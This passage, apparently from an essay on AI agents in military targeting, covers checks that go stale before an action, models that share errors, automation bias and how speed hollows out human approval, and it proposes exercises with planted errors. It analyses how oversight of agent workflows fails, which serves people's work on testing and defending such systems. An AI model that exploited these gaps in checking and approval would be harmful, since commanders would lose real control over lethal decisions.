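Zheng and colleagues tested a version of this on a working database. In 36 runs, they timed a second program to change the data after the last check and just before the agent's action, sometimes by revoking an approval. Every procedure that relied only on checks by models made the same 12 unsafe changes, however good its evidence had been. When the database rechecked all the conditions as part of making the change, it made no unsafe changes in the whole experiment of 216 runs. In a smaller test with random delays, the data changed between the last check and the action in four of 20 runs, and each procedure made three unsafe changes.

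The pattern is therefore likely wherever the check and the action are separate steps. A missile strike is an extreme case, because the last check comes before launch and people may enter the building while the missile is in flight. Before launch, a well-designed workflow could do much better than the headquarters at Bagram, since one command could halt every agent at once. But someone would still have to give that command without waiting to confirm the report. When officials announced Agent Network, they promised testing and oversight but did not describe how anyone would stop it.

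### Fatigue, fear and rivalry

Some causes of the accidents have no direct counterpart in software. The special forces team in Kunduz had hardly slept in four days. The F-15 pilots may have hurried because F-16s were on their way. Several witnesses had reason to fear for their careers. An agent does not need sleep and has no career to protect, although a model's recall gets worse as its context fills up.

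An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that a planning agent could also reduce "groupthink, favor-chasing, and counterproductive biases", but this looks too optimistic about groupthink in teams of agents. Forecasting agents have persuaded a correct minority to change its view, and Reid and colleagues list conformity among the six main ways in which agent teams fail.

Rivalry may move to the people who run the agents. Hegseth ordered the chief AI office to rank projects by speed and impact, and to base future funding decisions mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. A project manager who adds a slow check will lower the project's rank unless somebody also counts the mistakes the check prevents.

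### Models that make the same mistakes

Two instances of one model differ only in the text they are given, while two officers from the same academy also differ in experience. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured the consequences in 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents ran the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which at least one did. Some of these joint failures may have happened because the first agent passed bad work to the second. But the two agents' failures were less closely linked when the second ran a different model, so sharing a model evidently contributed. Choosing a different model from another company did not weaken the link further.

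Different models also share errors:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they often give the same wrong answer. More accurate models did so more often.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time.
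- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that models from OpenAI and Anthropic share confident errors, although it compared them on only 46 questions.

The Colombian result resembles the accidents because at least one member of the group nearly always had the right answer, but it was lost when the answers were combined. Voting is a poor way to recover that answer when most voters share the same misconception.

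People make correlated mistakes too. Nancy Leveson, whose analysis of the 1994 shootdown appears earlier, had already found in an experiment with John Knight that programmers working separately do not make independent errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repetition of that experiment with coding agents running 23 models, which again produced many shared failures. It also notes that a model acting as a judge tends to favour models similar to itself.

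Eight suppliers can now provide models for the Pentagon's most secret networks, according to Kane and Chaudhry, so a command could have one company's model check another's. That is worth doing, but the models' errors may not be independent. Hegseth also wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, so the command would have to measure which models fail together again after every replacement.

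### Speed and trust in the machine

Automation bias is the tendency of people to rely too much on automated systems. It can lead them to follow bad advice from the machine (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence about Minab, which would be an example of an error of omission.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested the first form with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm, which suggests that military education may reduce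 the problem.

The evidence is encouraging but limited. The cadets took a survey of about 12 minutes for a small amount of course credit. No one's life depended on their answers, and no superior was waiting for a target list. The study also doesn't show how officers behave after a system has been right many times. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for agents, improving them will make people less likely to catch the remaining mistakes.

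People can also trust machines too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes, where the crew rejected correct output from the Aegis system. The crew did reject correct altitude data, but their false identification of the aircraft also began with a reply on the ship's own equipment. Advice to trust the machine more would not have helped them decide which display to believe.

Speed makes both problems harder to manage. In its March article on Claude, Defense One concluded that Maven let Central Command acquire targets faster than people could verify them. Klare quotes a researcher who fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly said human approval may not be enough to ensure control. An officer with ten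 seconds for each target can approve a list but can hardly investigate it, so the promise that a commander makes every decision means little unless we also know how long the commander has for each one.

### The case for agents

Optimists can reply that the human organisations in these accidents are easy to improve on. An agent can search every database it is allowed to open, for every target, and repeat the search an hour before the strike. It will do the thousandth search as carefully as the first if the software starts each one with a fresh context. Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company and edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that he had watched such systems "compress weeks of analyst work into an afternoon". A basic check of 1,000 targets would take a small team days, but agents working in parallel could finish it in a morning.

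Logs are another advantage. The Vincennes did not record its internal voice circuits, and investigators still disagree about what the crew said. A workflow can record which source each agent opened and how old the information was. Zheng and colleagues propose attaching such details to every tool result and counting checks that use the same source as a single check. A commander could then see before the strike that three approvals all depend on one old entry, which none of the officers in the four accidents had a comparable way to do.

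This case is convincing about what agents make possible, but it depends on how commands use the time they save. Kahn and colleagues cite a US Army corps that used Maven to match, with 20 people, the targeting performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. A commander could assign many of the people freed up to checking. In the Iran campaign, however, Central Command struck at more than twice the pace of the 2003 war's opening phase, while the Pentagon was cutting the staff who worked on civilian harm. Pashkov himself warned of a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

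### Tests that could decide the question

An exercise with planted errors would be the most direct test. Organisers would insert wrong entries into a copy of a target database and put the corrections in other systems, as happened in Minab. Three groups would then review the list: experienced staff, agents, and staff working with agents. The organisers would count the wrong targets each group kept and the valid ones it removed, since a group could score perfectly on the first count by rejecting everything. They should not tell participants how many errors there are.

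A single exercise with 20 planted errors could distinguish fairly well between checks that fail independently and checks that always fail together. In the invented example, at least one error would get through in only about 2% of exercises if the checks were independent, compared with about 88% if they always failed together. Measuring the cases in between would take hundreds of planted errors.

The organisers could test other patterns in the same exercise:

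- They could mark some labels "possible" and see how many are still marked that way on the final list.
- They could send a credible report of a school or hospital after approval, and time how long the workflow takes to stop.
- They could give one agent a warning and record whether the orchestrator blocks the target, asks a person or continues.
- They could vary how long officers have for each target and compare how many planted errors they catch.

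Records from real operations would show whether the safeguards still work in wartime. Useful figures include how often commanders reject an option, how long they spend on each one, and how often they override a warning about old data. If rejections stay close to zero while planted errors pass through, the commander's approval is adding little. The optimists would have strong evidence if agents and staff together let fewer wrong targets through than staff alone at the pace of a real campaign, but the Pentagon has published no such comparison.
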